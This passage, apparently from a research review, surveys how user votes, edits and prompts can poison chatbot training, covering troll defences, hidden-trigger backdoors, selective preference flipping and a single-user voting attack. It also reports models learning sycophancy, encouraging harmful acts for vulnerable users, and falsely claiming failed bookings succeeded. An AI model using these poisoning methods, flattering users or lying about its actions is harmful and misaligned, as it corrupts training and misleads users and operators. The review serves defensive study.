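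The last method replaces the ban on users with a score. The trust in a message is the probability that the held-out classifier gave to the label its author chose. The method then mixes this with the author's record:

score = α × (trust in this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the author's other messages)

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between a message's own trust and the average trust of the sender's other messages. Suppose two people send doubtful messages, each with a trust of 0.6, and α is 0.5. If the first person's other messages average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If the second person's average 0.2, the score is 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the operator keeps the first message and removes the second, though the classifier rated them equally plausible.

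The table gives the final classifier's error rate for each kind of troll. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to take out all the bad data.

| Trolls in the data | No defence | Remove messages | Remove users | Remove both | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
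| Master | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, removing suspicious messages cut the classifier's error rate from 31% to 19%, and also removing the worst users cut it to 12%. Even perfect removal left it at 8%, because the classifier then had fewer messages to learn from. Combining the two methods worked best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the gaslight troll, and raised the error rate by only one percentage point when there were no trolls.

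It achieved this even though it was not very accurate on individual messages. With standard trolls, it found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. Removing some honest labels evidently did much less harm than keeping false ones. The averages come from ten runs, or five for the soft score, and Ju and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

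### Why the gaslight trolls won

Against gaslight trolls, no defence improved on the undefended classifier's error rate of 21%. Soft bootstrapping matched it, and every other defence raised it to between 28% and 38%.

Ju and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because the data contains no correctly labelled examples of the difficult unsafe messages. Cross-checking also assumes that trolls' labels will differ from the model's predictions, but here the trolls' labels had helped to train the model. About half the messages in every fold were unsafe but labelled "safe". A classifier trained on two folds learns to label such messages safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels in the third. When a helper correctly labels a message unsafe, the classifier may predict "safe", and the defence then removes the helper's label.

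The detection figures fit this explanation. Removing individual messages caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples, and 71% of the messages it removed were honest. In a training set of 200, it would discard about 12 troll messages and 29 honest ones. Removing users reportedly eliminated 63% of the troll examples and no honest ones, yet it produced the worst error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues do not explain why. The small validation set may still have contained enough false labels to distort the training.

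Of the six kinds of troll, this one most resembles an adversarial upvoter. A hostile user who upvotes a coded insult that the output filter missed is also giving a false "good" label to bad text that looks harmless. The test probably understates the damage in one respect, because the final 1,000 messages were all ordinary, and the classifier might have done even worse on the subtle abuse that the trolls had been promoting.

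The comparison is limited because gaslight trolls write the messages they mislabel, whereas in adversarial upvoting the bot writes them. SafetyMix also trains a classifier, not a generator. An operator could use a classifier like this as an output filter or a reward model, and a corrupted one would then let through or reward the wrong replies, but the study didn't measure the effect on a generator's output. It also didn't repeat the cycle of training, release and new feedback, and Ju and colleagues leave open whether errors would grow or correct themselves over several rounds.

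All the user-based methods also depend on knowing which messages come from the same person. If a troll spreads ten labels over ten fake accounts, each account has only one label and no other messages to judge it by. The methods in SafetyMix have no equivalent of Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, so a new account has as much influence as an old one until it disagrees with the model.

### A test on real messages

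Ju and colleagues also tried to find trolls among BlenderBot 3's actual users. Paid raters judged 527 human messages from 81 conversations, and the researchers compared the soft score with a method that looked at one message at a time. At a range of settings, the soft score raised fewer false alarms for the same share of poor messages found.

These users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its author had called it safe. This setup resembles the gaslight case, in which everything had failed, except that the checking model was a ready-made safety classifier trained on clean data instead of on the suspects' own labels. Many of the real trolls were also openly rude, which makes them much easier to catch than users who write subtle abuse. The test supports judging people by their record when the operator has a trustworthy model, but it provides little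 evidence about false votes because it involved none.

### Training the generator: BlenderBot 3x

The next step was to train the chatbot itself on what the public had said to it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) described the result, BlenderBot 3x. The experiments used about 227,000 conversations from August to November 2022.

A conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations did. With a 1% threshold the figure would have been 47%, so any estimate of the hostile share depends heavily on the threshold. Publicity may also affect the share. Xu and colleagues recall far less hostility among the visitors whom a small advertising campaign brought in before the launch than among those who came after the press coverage. The raters' judgements do not clearly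 confirm this, since they called about 13% of messages rude or inappropriate in the early sample and 10% in the later one.

Many users who were rude to the bot apparently still voted honestly. In adversarial conversations, raters approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 77% of those that nobody had voted on. If trolls had been systematically upvoting bad replies, the liked ones should have scored lower. Rude users also voted less often than others. Flags were less reliable than likes, since raters approved of 46% of the replies that users had marked inappropriate.

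Xu and colleagues then trained reward models to predict whether raters would call a reply good. A model trained on users' votes was right 80.7% of the time. After the researchers removed users whose votes disagreed too often with the predictions, as in SafetyMix, accuracy rose to 82.0%. The gain is small, which could mean that there were few vote trolls or that the method missed them.

Paid judgements helped much more. A reward model trained on about 1,900 of them, without any user votes, was 82.5% accurate, slightly better than one trained on some 79,000 votes. Using all the paid judgements raised accuracy to 88.8%, and adding the cleaned votes raised it to 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid raters somewhat, because the test used labels from people like them. Even so, a modest set of trusted labels seems worth paying for if an operator worries about manipulation, since attackers cannot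 alter those labels through the vote buttons.

The researchers trained the generator in the ordinary way on good replies and with a technique called Cringe loss on bad ones. For each word of a bad reply, Cringe loss picks another word to which the model gives a high probability, and trains the model to make that word more likely than the original. The researchers compared several sources of training data on a small version of the bot with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

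| Data added to the bot's training | Replies scored as good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
| Bot replies with users' own votes | 85.1% |
| Bot replies labelled by a reward model trained on votes | 89.5% |
| Bot replies labelled by a reward model trained on votes, paid judgements and safety data | 90.4% |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% |

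Imitating users made the bot worse, as it had with Bot or Not. Using their votes directly helped only slightly, and the larger gains came from a reward model that could label every reply, including the many without votes. The scores in the last few rows are probably inflated, because the researchers scored the replies with the same reward model that had labelled the training data.

Despite the better score, the bot gave fewer safe replies in the most hostile conversations. After one round of training on the best reward model's labels, 59.8% of the small bot's replies there were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original version. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model gave too much weight to qualities other than safety, and that it labelled some unsafe replies as good.

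They had more success building an inner filter into the generator. They found places in the conversations where the bot had said something unsafe and trained it to answer there with a polite refusal. When they trained it on a single stock refusal, the bot used it everywhere, and the share of replies scored as good fell to 39.7%. The researchers then varied the wording to mention the topic, and also trained the bot not to refuse in harmless conversations. After that, the safety classifier rated at least 99.6% of its replies safe at every level of hostility, and the share scored as good returned to 90.4%.

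Xu and colleagues trained the full-size bot, which has 175 billion parameters, in three rounds. They labelled the replies with the reward model and an updated safety classifier, and threw out positive examples from anyone who had written something unsafe. Raters judged 94.4% of the new bot's replies good, up from 85.3%, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Real users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%.

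This is good evidence that a generator can improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls, but weaker evidence that the troll filter was responsible, because the researchers didn't train a full-size version without it. The raters also saw only conversations that had been harmless up to that point. The filter judged people by what they wrote, so an attacker who chatted politely and upvoted the wrong replies would have passed.

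### When staying in the conversation counts as a vote

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used BlenderBot's public conversations to test several signals other than votes, including whether the user replied and how cheerful the reply was. They trained a classifier to predict each signal, had a small BlenderBot 3 write 20 possible replies, and picked the one with the highest predicted score.

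When Pang and colleagues picked the replies most likely to get any answer, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and that of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. They suggest that the bot was provoking people into responding. When they instead picked replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, the shares fell to 8.5% and 6%. A language model judged the replies, though it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time.

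No attacker was involved. But if the bot counts any user reply as approval, trolls can reinforce a vile message without upvoting it, just by continuing the conversation, as they probably would anyway.

Chai, an app on which people chat with invented characters, used signals of this kind on a much larger scale. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would ask the bot to try again. The app then generated several replies, usually four, and showed the one with the highest score. The best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the number of people still using the app after 30 days by about 30%.

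Explicit ratings were less useful to the company. Users gave 84% of rated replies the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings barely lengthened conversations. Irvine and colleagues left the generator's weights unchanged, so a poisoned reward model could at most pick the worst of four replies from the generator.

That protection disappears if the company trains the generator on what users supply. Chai also let people rewrite the bot's replies, and Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) trained a model on those edits in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*. Before this training, an automated classifier gave the model's replies an average safety score of 60.0%. Training on all the edits lowered the score to 45.7%, while training only on edits that had passed a moderation filter raised it to 70.2%.

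Lu and colleagues do not claim that anyone was attacking the system. Many of the people who added unsafe text presumably just wanted a racier conversation, but their edits moved the model in the direction an attacker would choose. The company might not have noticed from its usage figures, because people were more likely to return to the less safe model than to the starting model. When Lu and colleagues put an output filter on the less safe model, its safety score rose to 62.2%, and even more people came back.

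Replika, which offers an AI companion, says it uses upvotes and downvotes to adjust its language model. According to the company, people tend to upvote replies that agree with them, so the model may learn to agree too much. It warns that the model may then endorse controversial statements, including ones from users with "the intention to manipulate or abuse the model". Replika does not report a coordinated attack or any poisoning through votes, and ordinary users who upvote flattery could also teach the model to agree too much.

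## Poisoned preference data in language models, 2023 to 2024

Companies like Meta and Replika use votes to train models through preference tuning, which makes preferred replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups corrupted copies of the data used for such training to see how many false preferences it took to change what a model wrote. The share required ranged from 0.3% of the data to more than 25%. Much of the difference depends on what each attacker could edit and whether the attack used a hidden trigger.

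### From votes to weights

Developers usually collect preference data in pairs. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the older form of preference tuning, the developer first trains a reward model on these choices. It gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose:

probability that people choose *a* over *b* = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

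Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), a function that converts any number into a probability. If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, the model expects 73% of people to choose *a*. When somebody has chosen *a*, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

L(reward model) = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*))

The loss is large if the reward model assigned a low probability to the person's choice. Reducing the loss raises the score of the chosen reply relative to that of the rejected one.

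The developer then trains the generator to write replies that score well, often with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A generator trained on the score alone may learn to write nonsense that the reward model scores highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let *h*(*y*) be the logarithm of how many times more likely the generator is to write *y* now than before this training. PPO maximises the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β*h*(*y*), where a larger β keeps the generator closer to the original.

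*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The generator that best balances score against penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(*r*/β), apart from a factor that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The difference between two replies' scores must therefore equal β[*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)]. Putting that into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the generator itself:

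L(DPO) = −log σ(β[*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)])

Reducing it makes the chosen reply gain probability relative to the rejected one.

Social platforms seldom show two replies side by side, and mostly record a thumbs up or down on one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from these single votes:

L(KTO, thumbs up) = λ₁(1 − σ(β[*h*(*y*) − *z*]))

L(KTO, thumbs down) = λ₂(1 − σ(β[*z* − *h*(*y*)]))

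The reference point *z* is the average of *h* over the replies the generator currently writes. An upvote pushes a reply's *h* above *z* and a downvote pushes it below, and the two λs set how much each kind of vote counts.

### What a false vote does

In all three methods, an attacker only has to reverse the recorded preference, by swapping *a* and *b* or changing a thumbs down to a thumbs up. The formulas have no term for who voted or why, so training raises the probability of the bad reply exactly as it would for a good one.

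A false vote can change a reward model's scores more than an honest one, because each vote's effect is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. Suppose the model already scores a coded insult 3 points below a harmless reply, which corresponds to a 95% probability that people will choose the harmless reply. One more honest vote then has a weight of 0.05, while a vote for the insult has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much.

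The scores settle where the pushes balance, at a gap of ln(honest votes/false votes). The harmless reply stays about 2.9 points ahead if 5% of the votes on this comparison are false, and 1.1 ahead if 25% are. The insult overtakes it only when most of the votes are false, and the generator's training then amplifies its lead. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a 60% majority for the insult would eventually multiply its odds against the harmless reply by 1.5^10, or about 58, although developers normally stop training long before then.

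An attacker has little chance of casting a majority of all votes on a busy platform, but can much more easily cast a majority on one kind of prompt. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a secret word or phrase, called the trigger, to the poisoned prompts. Honest users never type the trigger, so the attacker casts every vote on prompts that contain it, even if those prompts make up only 0.5% of the dataset. The model can then learn different preferences for prompts with and without the trigger.

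KTO responds a little differently to false votes because its updates are largest for replies near the reference point and shrink for those far from it in either direction. A false upvote on a reply that training has made very unlikely therefore has little effect. Some later defences use losses with a similar tolerance for noise. KTO's tolerance probably gives little protection against adversarial upvoting, because the hostile user upvotes a reply that the generator has just written, and such replies are, by definition, at the reference point on average.

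### Flipping the right labels

The simplest attack on preference data reverses some of the choices without changing the text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, used it to make a model write longer replies, which would cost more because companies often charge by the token. They used LLaMA-7B and a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons in which people had picked the safer of two replies. They flipped 5% of the choices, trained a reward model on the altered data and then trained the generator with PPO.

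Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, took the pairs in which the longer reply had lost, kept those in which the two replies were about equally safe, and flipped the preference in the pairs with the largest difference in length. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one on 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When they instead flipped a random selection of the pairs in which the longer reply had lost, the model gave longer answers on 57% of prompts.

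RankPoison's careful flips also damaged safety less than random flips did, which made them harder to notice. A separate classifier rated 7.4% of the clean model's replies as harmful, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after the random flips. The same method also made a model use exclamation marks in 76% of its replies, up from under 2%, after 5% of the choices favoured them.

Removing suspicious examples helped only partly. When the researchers dropped the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss, the poisoned model still gave longer answers on 65% of prompts, and its share of harmful replies rose to 12%. Some of the discarded comparisons were presumably honest safety judgements that were difficult for the model.

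*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks meant to make a reward model favour or reject particular outcomes. The attackers it considers might create fake accounts, break into real ones or bribe annotators. They can flip a limited number of choices but cannot edit the text. One of the paper's two approaches flips the comparisons most similar to the target. In a safety test on LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the choices succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the existing defences tested made almost no difference. In other areas, such as controlling simulated robots and recommending products, many attacks needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the choices.

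The 0.3% figure is low partly because the attacker only needed chosen target replies to outscore others, which is easier than changing a model's preferences in general. Wu and colleagues also found that the poisoned reward model significantly affected a generator trained with it.

### Hidden triggers

A much more ambitious backdoor would switch off a model's safety training on any subject. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. They simulated this by adding the word to prompts in a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and reversing the corresponding choices.

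The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean one based on LLaMA-2 7B scored the safer reply higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the secret word. After Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, that figure fell to 43% when the word was present. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%, so the reward model usually scored the more harmful reply higher. Without the word, its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

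The generator was much harder to corrupt. For models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were false. A dishonest annotator chooses between replies while the reward model's data is being collected, but cannot control what the generator writes during reinforcement learning. A poisoned reward model can reward a harmful reply only after the generator produces one, and more poisoned prompts give the generator more chances to do so. A second training pass over the data made the attack work at 3%, though less well, as did limiting the attack to one subject, murder.

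The researchers inferred from this that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw. If so, a large honest dataset would be good protection, but relying on that is risky given the 2025 experiments with near-constant numbers of poisoned samples.

DPO has no reinforcement learning stage to hinder an attacker. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the backdoor attack with DPO on the same dataset, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. When they poisoned comparisons at random, they needed about 4% to 5% of the data, much as with PPO. When they selected which comparisons to poison, 0.5% was enough to produce harmful replies. GPT-4 rated the replies for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 averaged 3.4 with 0.5% of comparisons poisoned selectively,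 the same as with 4% poisoned at random.

To choose which comparisons to poison, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a model on the clean data and looked for those in which it most strongly favoured the winning reply. A false vote has the most effect on these comparisons, as in the example with the coded insult. A similar selection had not helped against PPO, possibly because the separate reward model weakens its effect. The best comparisons also differed between models. Of the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either, so someone attacking a company's private model would have to guess which comparisons to use.

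Without a trigger, even carefully chosen false preferences had to make up about 25% of the data, at which point they did roughly as much harm as 50% chosen at random. This result is more relevant to a platform whose users want to make a chatbot offensive to everybody, because a secret trigger word is of little use to them. It is also what one would expect if false votes have to compete with honest votes on the same kinds of prompts. The researchers considered 25% impractical, but that figure is a share of the comparisons, and honest votes can be so rare that a small group could supply a quarter of the comparisons.

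### From the reward model to the generator

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied in more detail how a poisoned reward model leads to a poisoned generator. They tried to make a model mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, without a trigger. To do this, they inserted new comparisons into two public datasets. One had been compiled from Reddit by turning users' upvotes and downvotes into preferences. The other was a set of helpfulness judgements from Anthropic.

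The attackers used a language model to write the planted replies, which closely resembled the originals but mentioned the target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. Most of the added comparisons ranked a planted reply above one that people had rejected. Others trained the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with a sentiment the attackers didn't want. Together, the added comparisons made up 1% of the Reddit comparisons and about 5% of Anthropic's. The attackers also added the planted replies to the examples that the generator first learned to imitate.

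The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter generator with best-of-N instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the generator wrote 32 replies to each prompt, the reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the generator trained on the selected replies. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of the top replies. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks worked. In ten of the twelve attacks meant to promote a target, the model ended up praising it in at least 95% of its top replies, whatever the question. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce.

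An attack's success depended on how often the reward model scored a planted reply above the reply that people had originally preferred. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when it did so in at least 82.8% of test pairs. The exception was bad publicity for Coca-Cola, which appeared in 11% of replies although the reward model scored the planted reply higher in only 71.4% of pairs.

Winning a bare majority of pairwise comparisons is not enough under best-of-N, because a planted-style reply has to beat 31 others. If those contests were independent, a reply with an 82.8% chance of winning each one would come first only 0.3% of the time, and a reply with a 95% chance would come first about 20% of the time. The actual odds are better, since a reply that beats one rival will probably beat similar ones. Still, a modest bias in the reward model can fail to affect which reply is chosen when the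 generator offers many ordinary ones. The exact threshold comes from these 24 attacks and may not apply to other models or methods.

An attack also depends on the generator producing suitable replies for the reward model to pick. Every attack succeeded if more than 5.3% of the generator's replies already mentioned the target in the intended way before the first round. At that rate, about 82% of prompts would have at least one such reply among the 32, compared with about 28% at a rate of 1%.

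Repeated rounds magnify the effect. Suppose 2% of replies mention the target and the reward model always scores those replies highest. The chance that at least one of 32 replies to a prompt mentions the target is 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%, so nearly half the next round's training examples contain the mention. If the generator reproduces the mention at that rate, almost every prompt in the following round will have at least one reply that contains it. Real reward models are less consistent and real generators imitate less exactly, but in most of the experiments a single round was enough to double the mentions the attacker wanted.

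This partly answers a question that Ju and colleagues had left open about chatbots trained in several rounds. Errors can grow from round to round if the reward model stays poisoned. However, Best-of-Venom had no users voting between rounds, and on a real platform people tired of hearing about Coca-Cola might downvote it. The loop also depended on poisoning both the generator and the reward model. When the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned generator's replies, it picked few with planted mentions until those made up most of the choices. They therefore suggest using different sources of data for the generator's initial training and for the reward model.

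### Newer and larger models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models, including later releases such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons so that models trained on them with DPO would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with the trigger, an ordinary short question.

The table gives the average increase in mentions of the four targets when the trigger was present, in percentage points.

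| Model family | Version and parameters | Increase in mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 2, 7 billion | 67 |
| Llama | Llama 2, 13 billion | 12 |
| Llama | Llama 3, 8 billion | 43 |
| Llama | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18 |
| Qwen | Qwen 1.5, 14 billion | 82 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 8 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 78 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 54 |
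| Yi | Yi 1.5, 9 billion | 1 |

Neither a model's age nor its size reliably predicted its resistance to poisoning, so an operator would have had to test it. The smaller Llama models became more resistant with each release, but the two Qwen models with 14 billion parameters were almost equally vulnerable. The larger Llama 2 resisted better than the smaller one, but in the Qwen 2.5 family the models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters were the worst affected. Results for a single model also varied widely with the target. The poisoned Llama 3.1 mentioned Trump 47 percentage points more often than a clean version did, but immigration less than 1 point more often.

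Fu and colleagues also found that the effect could spread to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, so a search for the exact phrase would not have found every trigger that worked. Without a trigger, most of the models mentioned the targets at a rate within 2 percentage points of normal.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages are best read as results for that generation. Reviewers still rely on these figures. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, repeats the 5% figure for universal backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters and describes DPO as surprisingly susceptible to poisoned preferences.

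### What these attackers could do that a user cannot

Only some of these studies are open to the common objection that the attackers write both the prompt and the answer, whereas an ordinary user types a prompt and can only vote on whatever answer the generator produces. *LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 study of attacks by ordinary users, contrasts its method with earlier ones on these grounds.

| Study | What the attacker changes | How the attacker picks examples | Share poisoned |
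|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choices | Searches the whole dataset | 5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Choices | Searches all or part of the dataset | 0.3% in the safety test |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and choices | At random | 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Prompts and choices | Uses a model trained on the clean data | 0.5% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Answers and choices | At random | 1% to 5% |
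| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and choices | At random | 3% |

The objection is strongest against the last two studies. The hardest part of the attack is getting a polished answer that praises Coca-Cola. The attacker supplies one directly, while a user would have to wait for the generator to write it. These studies describe a different danger, in which a developer downloads a public dataset that someone has tampered with.

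The studies based on false choices are closer to what a user can do, but Wang and colleagues searched the entire dataset for the choices that would do the most damage if flipped, whereas users see only their own conversations. Flipping choices at random, which requires no search, was much less effective.

Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator does not need to write the answers or see the dataset. A chatbot user who can write prompts and choose between two replies has nearly the same powers. The main difference is that the annotator compares answers from a model that has not yet had its safety training, so one of them may well be harmful. A user of a finished chatbot will often get two refusals, with no harmful reply to vote for.

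*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, September 2024) considers weaker attackers than earlier work did. They are ordinary users who supply only prompts, not answers or votes, and know nothing about the company's reward model. The attack relies on companies collecting users' prompts and reusing them in reinforcement learning, where the generator answers them and the reward model scores the answers.

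Every reward model makes mistakes, including scoring some toxic replies highly. If a user's prompts tend to produce such replies, the reward model rewards the generator for toxicity even if no one casts a false vote. Chen and colleagues built their prompts around a common word, such as a politician's name, so that the generator would associate that word with abuse and otherwise behave normally.

Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on LLaMA-2 7B, with 4,000 training prompts, of which 1% were hostile. When a prompt contained the chosen name, the poisoned model's replies scored 26.5% higher for toxicity with one way of preparing the prompts and 227% higher with another. The larger increase raised the average score from 0.08 to 0.25 on a scale that runs to 1, so most replies were probably still not abusive. They estimate that 2 to 10 users could supply the hostile prompts, based on an average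 of about 38 prompts per user in the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. At that rate, as few as six users could poison a set of 20,000 prompts, provided the company kept everything they typed.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues are not enough to support their conclusion that a hidden compromise may be inevitable wherever companies train on users' prompts. Their reward models were small, ready-made classifiers for toxicity or sentiment, which sarcasm and innuendo can fool fairly easily. A reward model trained on a large set of human preferences would make different mistakes, and perhaps fewer. Developers can also limit how many prompts they take from any one person, which would help a good deal against an attack by six people.

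## Ordinary users' votes in model training, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. The chatbot had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI said users' votes had helped cause the problem, although nobody had attacked the system.

### Votes that weakened a restraint

OpenAI finished releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on Friday 25 April. Its responses praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

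OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It also confirmed that OpenAI trains its models partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains a model on several scores, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

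Adding a new score to training can defeat an existing safeguard even if the safeguard itself is unchanged. Suppose the main score gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a vote-based score gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If training multiplies the vote-based score by a weight *w* and adds it to the main score, the flattering reply gets the higher total whenever *w* exceeds one third.

OpenAI has not published its weights, but Meta has published figures for a similar trade-off. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but each with a different weight on the hearts users were likely to leave.

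| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Farewells became more common because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed something unclear, though nobody had voted with that aim.

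OpenAI's evidence is less complete. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the votes' effect from that of the update's other changes, which involved the chatbot's memory and newer training data. Still, its engineers knew what they had changed, and their explanation fits Meta's measurements.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company sided with the users. The measures in that user trial included thumbs up and down, which are a poor check on a model trained on votes because they favour the same flattering replies that the training did.

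Attackers could also try to sway such a trial. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts, and about 0.1% of replies normally get a heart, so a script could produce a 28% increase by adding about 280 hearts per million replies. However, Meta assigned users to versions at random, so an attacker's hearts would be spread about evenly across all three versions unless the attacker could tell them apart, perhaps by tone.

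### Harm that only some users see

OpenAI's update flattered people in general, which made the change easier to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on feedback can teach a model to treat some users badly and everyone else well.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in repeated rounds of KTO, the method that learns from single votes. Other language models played the users and voted thumbs up or down. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rewarded it for encouraging them, and others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and advise the rest properly. It told them apart by the background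 information that came with each conversation.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. They tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm to the therapy chatbot's vulnerable users, even when those examples made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery, which could have given an operator false confidence. Using a second model to discard conversations with harmful replies before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. In the therapy task, the chatbot still became harmful, even though it had trained only on borderline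 conversations that passed the filter.

That last result is a problem for operators who rely on screening upvoted replies. If votes consistently favour the slightly worse of the acceptable replies, training can lead the model to produce replies that the filter would have rejected.

The users were simulated, and nobody knows what share of real people would reward a chatbot therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and list deliberate poisoning among the reasons someone might vote that way. Their results also suggest a limit on such an attack. If the model learns to misbehave mainly with people who resemble the attackers, most other users will not see the effect unless the attackers write like the people they want to harm.

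### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

*LLM Hypnosis*, a 2025 MIT study revised in 2026, tests whether a single hostile user could deliberately change a model. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the replies, but cannot write replies or access the training data. The attack prompt gives the model a true answer and a false one and has it pick one at random. The attacker then upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the true one.

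The element of chance matters because of how training uses a vote. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the false answer to the attacker's prompt. As with a reward model, the push from one upvote is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is tiny if the model is already almost certain to give that answer. The attacker can cast that vote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability *p*. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to

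*p*(1 − *p*)

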